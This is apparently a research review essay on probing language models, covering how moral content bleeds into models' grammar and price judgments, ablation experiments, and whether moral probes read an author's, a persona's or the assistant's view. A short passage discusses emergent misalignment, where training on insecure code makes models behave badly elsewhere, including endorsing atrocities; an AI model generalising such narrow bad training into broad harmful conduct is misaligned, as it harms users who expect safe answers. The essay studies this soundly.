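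The unaffected models all rate grammar well, and the link is partly mathematical. If a model's grammar ratings correlate with people's at 0.96, only about 8% of their variation is left for anything else, and their correlation with morality can't exceed about 0.33. The best models' correlations with morality are well below that limit.

Moral value influences the models' grammar ratings, with almost no influence in the other direction. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with people's grammar ratings, and the other models were similar. The ungrammatical "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life" was still rated a very good deed. However, most of these acts are clearly admirable or terrible, so bad grammar is unlikely to change how they are rated. Acts that people disagree about would better test whether grammar can affect moral ratings.

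Moral content also affected the models' price estimates. A second set of 68 sentences pairs the same acts with an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, at four price levels. Qwen2.5 7B's estimates of the object's value correlated with its moral ratings at 0.73, but with the logarithm of the actual price at only 0.30. The effect appeared in 19 models, including the closed models GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and was more widespread than the effect on grammar.

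### The same overlap in activations

The researchers used the mean-difference method to compute a moral direction and a grammar direction inside the models from separate sentences, with 48 contrasting pairs for each direction. The grammar pairs were everyday sentences such as "They were playing soccer last night" and "They was playing soccer last night". The moral pairs contrasted heroic acts, such as hiding a hunted child from soldiers, with atrocities. The researchers then scored the 68 test sentences along both directions at each layer.

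At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar scores correlated at 0.75. The number of grammatical errors had no significant effect on the moral scores, but moral content accounted for about three times as much of the variation in the grammar scores as the errors did. A second table in the appendix implies a ratio of only 1.4 for the same layer.

Layer 21 also has the highest correlation, so it shows the overlap at its strongest. At layer 19, errors accounted for more of the variation in grammar scores than moral content did.

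The results for two other models, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, are harder to interpret because the appendix gives conflicting figures. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, errors strongly affect the grammar scores in one table (F = 46.1, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them) but have almost no effect in another (F = 0.7). The tables for Mistral Small 24B conflict in the same way. If the lower figures are right, the supposed grammar direction barely tracks grammar in these models, and its correlation with morality provides little evidence about how they represent grammaticality.

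A correlation between scores also doesn't show how the model will rate anything. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and economic scores correlated at −0.80, but its moral and economic ratings had a strong positive correlation. In Qwen3 32B, moral content affected the grammar scores but hardly affected the ratings. Later layers may correct some of the overlap in such models.

Base models are bad at giving ratings on a scale, so the researchers compared only their activations with those of the chat versions. Both versions of all three models had significant correlations between moral and grammatical scores, so chat training isn't necessary for the overlap, though it can change the overlap drastically. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations in layers 16 to 19 were about the same before and after chat training. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlations at layer 21 differed by 1.07, and since correlations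 range from −1 to 1, one must have been positive and the other negative.

### A worked example of overlap

Suppose activations have two dimensions. The moral direction is (1, 0) and the grammar direction is (0.6, 0.8), so both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6. A good act moves the activation two units along the moral direction, and a bad act moves it two units the opposite way. Correct grammar moves it one unit along the grammar direction, and errors move it one unit the opposite way. The activation for a good act in a correct sentence is then 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Its moral score is 2.6, and its grammar score is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2.

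| Sentence | Activation | Moral score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good act, no errors | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Good act, errors | (1.4, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Bad act, no errors | (−1.4, 0.8) | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Bad act, errors | (−2.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | −2.2 |

Morality and grammaticality are unrelated in these four sentences, but their scores correlate at 0.92. The ungrammatical sentence about a good act gets a higher grammar score than the grammatical sentence about a bad act.

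The scores in the example are also asymmetric, even though the angle between the directions is the same from either side. Grammar scores correlate more strongly with morality (0.77) than with grammatical correctness (0.64), while moral scores correlate at 0.96 with morality and only 0.29 with correctness. The scores differ in this way because the acts move the activations twice as far as the errors do. If this also holds in real models, the asymmetry may partly come from the choice of extreme acts and should shrink or reverse with mild acts and severe errors.

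We don't know how closely the real directions resemble this example. For the models that write text, *Value Entanglement* reports correlations between scores, not the cosine between the moral and grammar directions. Scores can also correlate because of which acts are in the test, for instance if the words describing the seven bad acts happen to score low along the grammar direction.

### Double ablation

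To find out whether the moral direction actually influences grammar ratings, the researchers altered the activations along it while the model was rating. With d as a direction of length 1, their formula is

x → x − α(d·x)d

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary, or single, ablation. The paper mainly uses α = 2, which it calls double ablation. This turns a moral score of 2.6 into −2.6 without changing the activation's length or its component at right angles to d.

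Double ablation of the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B's middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The same ablation made the model's grammar ratings agree more with people's. It also raised the correlation between the model's estimates of economic value and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of animals' sizes, which served as a control, did not change. Similar patterns appeared in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B.

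This is the best evidence that moral information interferes with grammar ratings, because general damage to the model would not make its ratings more accurate. The abstract of the first, shorter version of *Value Entanglement* describes the conflation as "repaired", while the latest version uses the more cautious phrase "an improvement or recovery". The researchers don't recommend suppressing moral information as a remedy, since that could do a lot of harm elsewhere.

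It is puzzling that double ablation worked better than single ablation. In the worked example, single ablation would fix the grammar scores completely. It leaves the activations at (0, 0.8) for correct sentences and (0, −0.8) for faulty ones, so the grammar scores become 0.64 and −0.64 whatever the act. Double ablation would merely reverse the bias:

| Sentence | Original grammar score | After single ablation | After double ablation |
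|---|---|---|---|
| Good act, no errors | 2.2 | 0.64 | −0.92 |
| Good act, errors | 0.2 | −0.64 | −1.48 |
| Bad act, no errors | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Bad act, errors | −2.2 | −0.64 | 0.92 |

The researchers found that double ablation had "more consistent and selective" effects, but they are not certain why. One possible explanation is that the model can recover the moral content after the ablation. The researchers altered one layer at a time, and the activations for words like "abandoned" and "children" still carry other information that later layers can use to infer what kind of act it was. Suppose that these layers add 1.2 to the grammar score for a good act and subtract 1.2 for a bad one. After single ablation, the four scores in the table become 1.84, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.84, so good acts still score higher. After double ablation, the reversed moral content cancels the recovered moral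 content, and the scores become 0.28, −0.28, 0.28 and −0.28, which depend only on the errors.

The same explanation would account for why single ablation affects moral ratings unreliably, because a correlation doesn't change when the model ranks the items the same way but over a smaller range of ratings. One could test this explanation by also ablating the moral direction in all the later layers. If it is right, single ablation should then be enough.

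### Other explanations for the ratings

The models may have misunderstood the task. A chat model that has learned to disapprove of confessions like "I stole medication" might rate any of them low, whatever the question. The researchers tried three changes to the prompt in the 11 affected models. When one of these added a definition of grammaticality that told the model to ignore plausibility, the effect remained significant in only six. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.05, so misunderstanding may explain most of the effect in that model. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed at about 0.5.

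Ten models still showed the effect after examples of rated sentences were added, and it was often stronger. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation rose to 0.72. The examples may have contributed to the increase, because the one with the highest grammar rating describes children playing happily in a garden. When asked to reason step by step, none of the 11 models showed a significant effect. They can therefore judge grammar separately from morality when they reason first, and the interference mainly affects quick ratings.

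Sentiment is harder to rule out. The researchers wrote another 68 sentences about pleasant or unpleasant events with no moral content, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. Pleasantness correlated significantly with grammar ratings in only one of the 11 models, and the correlation averaged less than 0.2, compared with 0.37 for morality. The researchers conclude that moral content, not sentiment, drives the effect. But the correlation was positive in all 11 models, which suggests that sentiment has a small effect. A dead rat is also much less upsetting than an attack on a crowd, so a stronger test would use events as upsetting as the bad acts but nobody's fault.

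A further test paired good acts with unpleasant circumstances and bad acts with pleasant ones. In one sentence, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In another, a stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the overpayment. These pairings lowered the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at 0.38, or 0.30 after adjusting for pleasantness. The pleasantness ratings came from Claude Opus 4.8, not people, but this is good evidence that sentiment alone does not explain the correlation in at least one model.

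Crimes and grammatical errors are both uncommon, so the models might have been reacting to improbable text. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.49 after adjusting for the probability of each sentence, and 0.40 in a set of sentences chosen so that the different error levels were equally probable.

The small number of acts remains a weakness. Four versions of a sentence about abandoning children aren't independent evidence about morality, so the effective sample is closer to 17 than to 68. Agreement among 11 models helps less than it seems to, because they all rated the same acts and the same quirk in the wording could have affected them all. The stallholder sentences also help here because they use a new set of 17 scenarios, but the researchers report that test only for Qwen2.5 7B.

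### How this fits with Li and Kim's result

Li and Kim found a grammar direction that is largely separate from plausibility, truth and emotional intensity. Their result doesn't contradict *Value Entanglement*, because they didn't test moral value and their method would probably have missed its influence.

Most of their tests used pairs of sentences with the same content, mostly about ordinary events. In the worked example, a morally neutral sentence has an activation of (0.6, 0.8) if it is grammatical and (−0.6, −0.8) if it isn't. The grammar scores are 1 and −1, so the grammar direction classifies every neutral sentence correctly despite its overlap with the moral direction. Even comparing two sentences about the same crime would not reveal the overlap, because the crime lowers both scores equally.

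Li and Kim deliberately avoided chat models, whereas *Value Entanglement* needed them to supply all its ratings. Qwen3 14B appears in both studies, as a base model in Li and Kim's and as a chat model in *Value Entanglement*. The base model had the highest success rate in Li and Kim's study when they trained on examples from linguistics papers. The chat model's grammar ratings were close to people's and had a correlation of only 0.11 with morality. At layer 19, moral content affected its scores along the grammar direction, but errors accounted for about three times as much of the variation. So the same model can have a useful grammar direction that moral content modestly affects.

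The choice of layer probably matters less. Li and Kim read only the last layer, while the overlap in Qwen2.5 7B was strongest at layer 21 of 28. But moral content still clearly affected that model's grammar scores at the last layer.

The grammar directions may matter more. The example grammar pairs in *Value Entanglement* mostly involve wrong verb forms in short sentences, and the paper uses only 48 pairs, while Li and Kim used 1,600 sentences for each probe. A direction computed from many kinds of error might respond less to moral content.

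To reconcile the two results, researchers could compute a direction of that kind at every layer in the base and chat versions of the same models, then use it to score sentences about a few hundred acts. The sentences would describe good and bad acts in nearly the same words, and each would have a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Researchers would score every sentence individually, because a moral influence on both versions could cancel out if they measured only the difference between them.

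If moral content shifted the scores, researchers could subtract the moral direction from the grammar direction, as Li and Kim did with plausibility. In the worked example, this changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which classifies all four sentences correctly. A similar result in real models would mean that grammaticality has its own representation, but that the usual method of finding it also captures some morality. If the corrected direction could no longer detect errors, the two norms would share a more basic representation of good and bad. If moral content didn't shift the scores, the overlap at layer 21 would probably result from the short list of grammar pairs or the 17 acts.

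### Possible causes

*Value Entanglement* suggests two causes. The first is the ambiguity of words like "good". People write of good deeds, good sentences and good purchases, and a model trained to predict text may be more efficient if it represents them partly in the same way. The second is training on feedback about the model's answers. Kind answers and well-written answers both receive high rewards, which may make their representations more similar.

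The overlap in base models fits the first cause, since those models have had no such feedback. The large difference between the two versions of Mistral Small 24B shows that later training also matters, but it doesn't show that rewards were responsible. Neither cause explains why the effect on ratings is almost absent in some models, because all of them learned from text that uses "good" in many senses. A more direct test would be to track one model through training and record when the overlap appears.

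The researchers also suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They suspect that the training shifts or reverses a direction that several kinds of value share, so the change spreads from one kind to the others. They have not tested this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. Moral content affected judgments of grammar and price, but grammar hardly affected moral judgments, whereas under their explanation a change in one narrow kind of value would have to spread into morality. Insecure code is also harmful in itself, so the bad behaviour could spread through a purely moral representation. Training a model to write ungrammatical but harmless text would distinguish between the two explanations. If the model began giving callous advice,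 that would strongly support the researchers' explanation.

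## Whose judgment a probe reads: the author's, a persona's or the model's

Even if researchers found a moral direction that was unaffected by grammar, sentiment and vocabulary, a high score for Ned's "Serves her right" could reflect Ned's approval, the storyteller's or the Assistant's. Representing the first two helps a model predict text, and chat training makes it useful to represent the third as well.

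### Guessing the author to predict the verdict

A model in training usually has to infer what kind of person wrote a text, and the next evaluative word often depends on that. Suppose that a passage about the dinner continues "Robbing the host was", and that the next word will be either "wrong" or "fair". If c is the text so far and a is a possible author, the best prediction is an average over the authors:

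P("wrong" | c) = Σ P("wrong" | a, c) · P(a | c), summed over all possible authors a

Suppose the passage was written by either a magistrate, who would write "wrong" 95% of the time, or a thief, who would write it 10% of the time. If the text so far makes the magistrate 80% likely to be the author, the model should give "wrong" a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. This is a weighted average of the magistrate's confident condemnation and the thief's confident approval, and it matches neither author's view.

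The prediction changes if the sentence "The old miser had it coming" appears earlier in the passage. The magistrate would write this with a probability of 1%, and the thief with a probability of 30%. Multiplying each author's earlier probability by these figures gives 0.008 for the magistrate and 0.06 for the thief, so the probability that the magistrate is the author is now 0.008 / 0.068, or about 12%. The probability of "wrong" falls to 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about 0.20. The predicted verdict has reversed, even though the robbery and both authors' opinions of it are unchanged.

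The clue matters much less for an act that both authors condemn:

| Act | Magistrate writes "wrong" | Thief writes "wrong" | Prediction before the clue | Prediction after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing the host | 95% | 10% | 78% | 20% |
| Drowning the host's dog | 98% | 90% | 96% | 91% |

A moral probe might detect the blended prediction, the view of one particular author, or a conventional verdict that doesn't depend on the author. All three are nearly the same for drowning the dog, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy on such acts which one it detects.

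Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's author, though only partially and with errors. In his simplest demonstration, a third of an imaginary encyclopedia's authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions that its author believed, with nothing to identify the author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time.

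That is about the best possible result, assuming that each token is one proposition and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. One time in 16, an author who believes everything will then draw all five propositions from the same set and look like a narrower author. This alone causes errors in about 2% of documents. The information about author type also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started it from the average activation for one of the narrower types, 89% of its output matched that type.

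He also describes an earlier experiment with real text and evaluations. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit tracked the reviewer's opinion of the film rather than any opinion of the network's own.

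Andreas concludes that if a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold a belief on the points they dispute. Some AI safety researchers similarly call a language model a simulator, which can produce characters with opposite goals without being any of them. In these terms, chat training makes the Assistant the most likely author of the model's replies, but the model can still represent the views of everyone else.

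### A probe that found Alice's opinion

Researchers looking for truth in activations ran into this problem in 2023. Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find what a model knows without labels. It takes a question with each possible answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a probe that gives the two versions confident probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if one answer is true and the other false. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this condition equally well, even one unrelated to truth.

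They then showed that such probes can find a character's opinion instead. They gave a model film reviews, each with an added sentence saying, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels found Alice's opinion and missed whether the review was actually positive. The prompt made her opinion prominent by introducing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. In a subtler test, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers when the topic was a company because she dislikes capitalism. The probes from contrast-consistent search differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies.

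Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the film-review probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking an opinion.

The finding applies most directly to methods like that of Schramowski and colleagues, who took the largest source of variation in BERT's representations of some questions to be the moral direction. Probes trained on labels did well in all of the Alice experiments. But labels help only if the character's opinion sometimes differs from the correct answer in the training texts. If every sentence about a robbery comes from someone who disapproves of it, a probe can learn the label from the writer's disapproval or from the wrongness of the act.

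### Moral probes under political personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether a moral probe's readings depend on the role a model is playing. They trained probes on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with no persona, using pairs of ordinary first-person acts. In one pair, the speaker either truthfully reports being ill or lies about being ill to avoid a shift at work. They then applied the same probes after giving the model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

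Three kinds of probe each classified about 99% of 400 unseen ordinary acts correctly: a logistic probe on all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector, one that used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one that combined the vectors for chosen words such as "ethical" and "wicked". Accuracy stayed high under both personas. Some of this success may come from vocabulary, since a word like "lied" reveals the answer.

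The personas greatly changed the probes' readings of 300 contested acts on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. Another model, GPT-5-mini, had predicted which acts liberals would endorse and which conservatives would. For the acts it predicted conservatives would endorse, each probe's median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona. The pattern was reversed for the acts it predicted liberals would endorse. Nearly all of these counted as acceptable with no persona, and the conservative persona lowered their probability of "acceptable".

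Vocabulary can't explain these shifts, because the acts and the probes were identical and only the system prompt differed. Nor can the persona simply be a vector p that the instruction adds to every activation, because that would change every score by the same amount:

θ·(x + p) = θ·x + θ·p

Switching from the liberal to the conservative persona raised the scores of conservative acts and lowered those of liberal ones. If the persona affected every act in the same way, all the scores would have moved in the same direction, so it must change how the model represents particular acts.

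A separate test with 9,493 common words shows this kind of reorganisation. With no system prompt, how far a word leaned towards "liberal" barely correlated with how far it leaned towards "good" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, the correlation rose to 0.75. Under the conservative persona, words that leaned towards "conservative" also leaned towards "good", with a correlation of 0.79. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained simple word models on partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models resembled the differences between the two personas, with an average correlation of 0.64 across eight chat models.

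The high accuracy on ordinary acts doesn't show that the probes detect a moral judgment independent of the persona, because the personas agree about such acts. Liberals and conservatives both condemn lying to an employer, and the magistrate and the thief both condemn drowning the dog. A persona that approves of everyday wrongs would be a better test.

The probe's reading with no persona isn't neutral either. The probe rated most of the contested liberal acts acceptable, and without a system prompt, the model also tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones in its replies. So on contested acts, the reading with no persona probably reflects the Assistant's leanings.

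A persona instruction may also leave some of the Assistant's judgment in place. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models picked the action that best fitted a stated value 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The drop was largest for Gemini, at 3.9% on average. One explanation is that the instruction raised the persona's probability in the mixture of authors without bringing it to 1. But real people don't always act on their values, so the models could also have been role-playing realistically.

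### The judgment or the coming reply

Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations at the last token before the model's reply, so the probes may detect whether the model is about to approve or object. This would produce the same results, because a model playing a liberal is more likely to object to a conservative act.

Research on emotions shows how well a reading at this position can predict readings during the reply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories about characters who felt them. They then used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation. Readings at the colon after "Assistant",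 just before the reply, correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

Kozlowski and colleagues also found persona effects when they averaged the activations over all tokens after the system prompt. The relations between word directions differed between personas in nearly the same pattern, but by half as much. The coming reply therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though they didn't run this check on the moral probes.

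The same difficulty affects comparisons between what a model represents and what it reports. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tests whether models fail to represent competitive motives in people or represent them but don't report them. It compares a probe's reading with the rating the model gives under a persona, and takes both from the position where the answer would appear. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence of an underlying judgment, because the same activations produce the answer, but a clear difference would be more informative.

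### Facts that mostly survive role-play

Role-play changed readings of truth much less in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026). In their main experiments, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters from the past. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed and matched them with falsehoods the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

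With only a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, adopting the persona raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believed, relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected. But the increase was too small to move the believed falsehoods to the true side of the scale, so the existence of the aether, for example, still scored as false when the model spoke as Darwin.

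Sturgeon and colleagues measured the effects of training on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training a model on 300 answers in character raised its readings for falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05. A more thorough method, training on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised them by 0.12. Models with emergent misalignment changed the most, with readings rising by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who had committed them. Those endorsements are the closest the study comes to moral judgment, and the results suggest that training can change a model's default reading in a way that ordinary role-play does not.

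These results seem to conflict with those of Kozlowski and colleagues. The difference between truth and morality can't fully explain the conflict, because the political personas shifted the outputs of truth probes too. Under the conservative persona, the median probabilities of "true" were well below 50% for contested claims that liberals tend to believe.

The position of the reading is probably part of the explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of the statement, before the start of the model's reply. The kind of claim may also matter. Nearly all modern writers who mention the aether say it doesn't exist, whereas modern writers disagree about voter fraud and guns. It is useful for a model to keep track of the settled answer about the aether even while it plays Darwin. Applying the political study's probes at the last word of each act would help separate the two explanations.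 If the persona's effect mostly disappeared there, the original readings would have depended on the coming reply.

### Judgments that change during a conversation

A conversation can also change a model's readings with no instruction to adopt a persona. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and read the activations at "Yes" or "No". Their measure is the score φ of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, summed over questions:

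margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Suppose a probe scores "Yes" at 3 and "No" at −2 for the question "Is it wrong to rob your host?", so the margin is 5. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the margin is −3 and the probe scores the wrong answer higher.

Margins for both facts and ethics became negative on "opposite day", when the user asked for the opposite of every real answer and the conversation included a few examples. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their directions tracked whichever answer the instructions called for, which is normally the true or ethical one. They therefore trained a new factual probe on examples that included opposite day. They did not do the same for ethics, so the ethics margin may have become negative only because the probe tracked the answer the instructions called for.

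Even the improved factual probe reversed during other conversations. In one, the model's side is about its own consciousness. In another, it is about the power of chakras and ends with the model describing itself as a god. Readings for general science questions stayed about the same, while those for questions on the conversation's topic flipped. Replaying another model's words as the model's side had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker.

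Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Readings for related questions hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. This fits the mixture-of-authors view, because a story's claims apply only within the story, and the Assistant is again the likely speaker once the story ends. If moral readings behave the same way, Ned's approval of the robbery should have little effect on the reading for a question the Assistant answers afterwards.

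These reversals are much larger than anything Sturgeon and colleagues found with prompts. The reason may be that the model's replies in the consciousness and chakra conversations already contained claims about the topic. A reply that contains a claim to be a god is stronger evidence of what the current speaker will say next than a prompt about Darwin's life is of what he would say about the aether. Where the reading is taken is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn.

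A changed reading can also mean that the probe's direction no longer matches the model's representation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, recomputed directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that the directions differed. Probes and steering also worked differently across personas.

Suppose that acceptability lies along (1, 0) when the model has no persona, but along (0.6, 0.8) when it plays a conservative. An act with the activation (−0.5, 2) scores −0.5 on the original probe, which classifies it as unacceptable. Along the persona's direction, it scores 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.3, which is acceptable. An obviously good act at (3, 4) scores 3 on the original probe and 5 along the persona's direction, so both classify it as acceptable. A probe can therefore stay accurate on ordinary acts even if the direction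 has partly rotated. Kozlowski and colleagues kept their moral probes fixed, so some of the shift on contested acts could come from rotation. Retraining the probes under each persona would show how much.

### The current speaker and the other speaker

Knowing whether models represent different speakers' judgments along different directions would help show whose judgment a probe reads. The nearest evidence again concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then computed separate directions for each speaker's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

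The direction for the human's anger during the human's turn was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Both were nearly at right angles to the directions for the other speaker's anger. Replacing the speakers' names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave nearly the same directions. The model distinguishes the current speaker from the other, but it doesn't seem to have special directions for the Assistant.

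Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would track a speaker's emotion continuously, even while the speaker hid it or talked about something else. A probe they trained on such dialogues performed well above chance on unseen examples, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that if the model does represent a speaker's emotion continuously, it probably doesn't use a simple direction to do so.

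If moral judgment works like this, a probe trained on people voicing their own opinions would read the approval of the current speaker, whether that is the user or the Assistant. No direction would represent the Assistant's values specifically. It is unclear whether moral judgment does work this way, because moral views usually last longer than feelings.

A model can represent the assistant's voice separately from moral content. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a probe distinguished text in the assistant's voice from neutral text with a peak accuracy of about 94% in OLMo-3. The direction for this voice was nearly at right angles to the directions for the moral foundations, with an average absolute cosine of 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 in the chat model. This suggests that moral probes don't just detect text that sounds like an assistant. It doesn't show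 whose judgment they read, because text in the assistant's voice can report somebody else's opinion.

### Grammar and the writer's habits

In grammar, the counterpart of the thief is a writer who follows different rules, such as those of the Norfolk dialect. After a page of Norfolk dialect, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to "The guest thank the host".

Models adapt to a writer's errors, as Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues showed in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022). They placed up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before BLiMP's minimal pairs and measured how often GPT-2 and five OPT models preferred the grammatical sentence. Wikipedia text made almost no difference. Grammatical examples of the same construction raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Examples with the same kind of error lowered it by more than 70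 points in the largest model, to far below chance, while other kinds of error lowered it by at most about 20 points.

Carelessness alone can't explain a result so far below chance. In Hu and colleagues' account of string probability, a careless writer has a higher error rate, ε, which narrows the gap in probability between a correct sentence and a faulty one. The faulty sentence becomes more probable only if the writer makes that error more often than not. The largest model was therefore predicting a writer who makes the error almost as a rule. Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to models learning from the preceding text, and found that overlap in vocabulary or sentence structure explained little of it.

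According to *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), linguists have traditionally assumed that context affects how people perceive both grammaticality and acceptability, but few have studied this systematically.

String probability changes with the writer, but a grammar probe's score might not. Li and Kim reversed the usual link between grammaticality and probability, and their probes hardly changed. A page of Norfolk speech might therefore make "thank" more probable in "The guest thank the host" without raising the probe's score for the sentence. In that case, the probe would be measuring standard English whoever was writing. If the score rose, the probe would be measuring the grammar of the inferred writer.

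The main probing studies, by Li and Kim and by Wang, Qiu and colleagues, cannot show which of these outcomes holds, because neither varied the writer or the persona. For now, the comparison with morality is uneven. A one-sentence instruction can reverse a moral probe's reading of a contested act, while the evidence that context reverses a grammatical preference comes from string probabilities measured after the model has seen many similar errors.

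### Author and persona vary separately in very few studies

The studies discussed here each change something different, and only the one on emotions varies two speakers independently:

| Study | What it measures | What changes | Whose view could explain the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | sentiment and topic | a character's opinion | the character's |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | truth and morality | the model's persona | the persona's, or its coming reply |
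| Sturgeon and colleagues | truth | the persona, by prompt or training | mostly neither the character's nor the prompt's |
| Lampinen and colleagues | truth and ethics | the role and the earlier conversation | the current speaker's |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | emotion | each speaker's emotion | separate directions for the current and other speaker |

In the political study, the contested acts are all in the first person, and the same user presents them whichever persona the model adopts. The results therefore show that the persona matters, but not whether the author does too. In the conversations about consciousness and chakras, the author and the persona change together, because the words that reveal the new role are in the model's own turns. Most of the moral training sets described earlier can't separate the author's judgment from the persona's, because the person who wrote the sentence,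 the person who labelled it and the Assistant would all condemn an act such as robbery.

The judgments of the author, the persona and the model can differ whenever a model handles someone else's text. A user might paste in a pamphlet that praises political violence and ask for a summary. If a probe gives one of the pamphlet's sentences a high moral score, the model may have correctly identified what the pamphlet's author approves of, which it needs to do to write the summary, or the Assistant's own standards may have shifted. The score can't distinguish these explanations unless the probe has been tested with author and persona varied independently.

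## Whether these representations guide what the model does

A probe may accurately detect a norm in a model's activations even if the norm has no effect on what the model does. Grammar and morality differ in this respect. Writers follow the rules of grammar in nearly every sentence, including sentences about crimes such as "The guest robs the host", so a model that predicts their words well will follow those rules too. It has no similar reason to avoid describing crimes, because people often write about crimes without committing them.

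### What a base model gains from each norm

During training, a model's error on each word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that came next, measured in bits. Suppose the next word after "The guest" is either "thanks" or "thank". A model that ignores grammar and gives each word a probability of 50% has an average error of 1 bit. If writers use "thanks" 99% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 99%, the average error falls to 0.08 bits.

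Now suppose that the next word is either "thanks" or "robs", in a crime novel whose guests rob their hosts half the time. Giving each word 50% again costs 1 bit on average, and the model can't do better without more information. If it gave "robs" only 1% because robbery is wrong, its average error would be 3.33 bits. The same habit would help in an etiquette guide, where guests say thanks 99% of the time. With these invented numbers, the average errors are:

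| Next word | Kind of text | Model ignores the norm | Model follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thanks" or "thank" | almost any | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| "thanks" or "robs" | etiquette guide | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| "thanks" or "robs" | crime novel | 1.00 | 3.33 |

Training therefore favours a model that follows grammar almost everywhere but avoids describing wrong acts only in the kinds of text that leave them out. A base model can still use moral acceptability to predict what comes later, since a robbery in a story makes anger, guilt or an arrest more likely to follow. In that case, moral acceptability affects how the story continues without making the robbery itself less likely.

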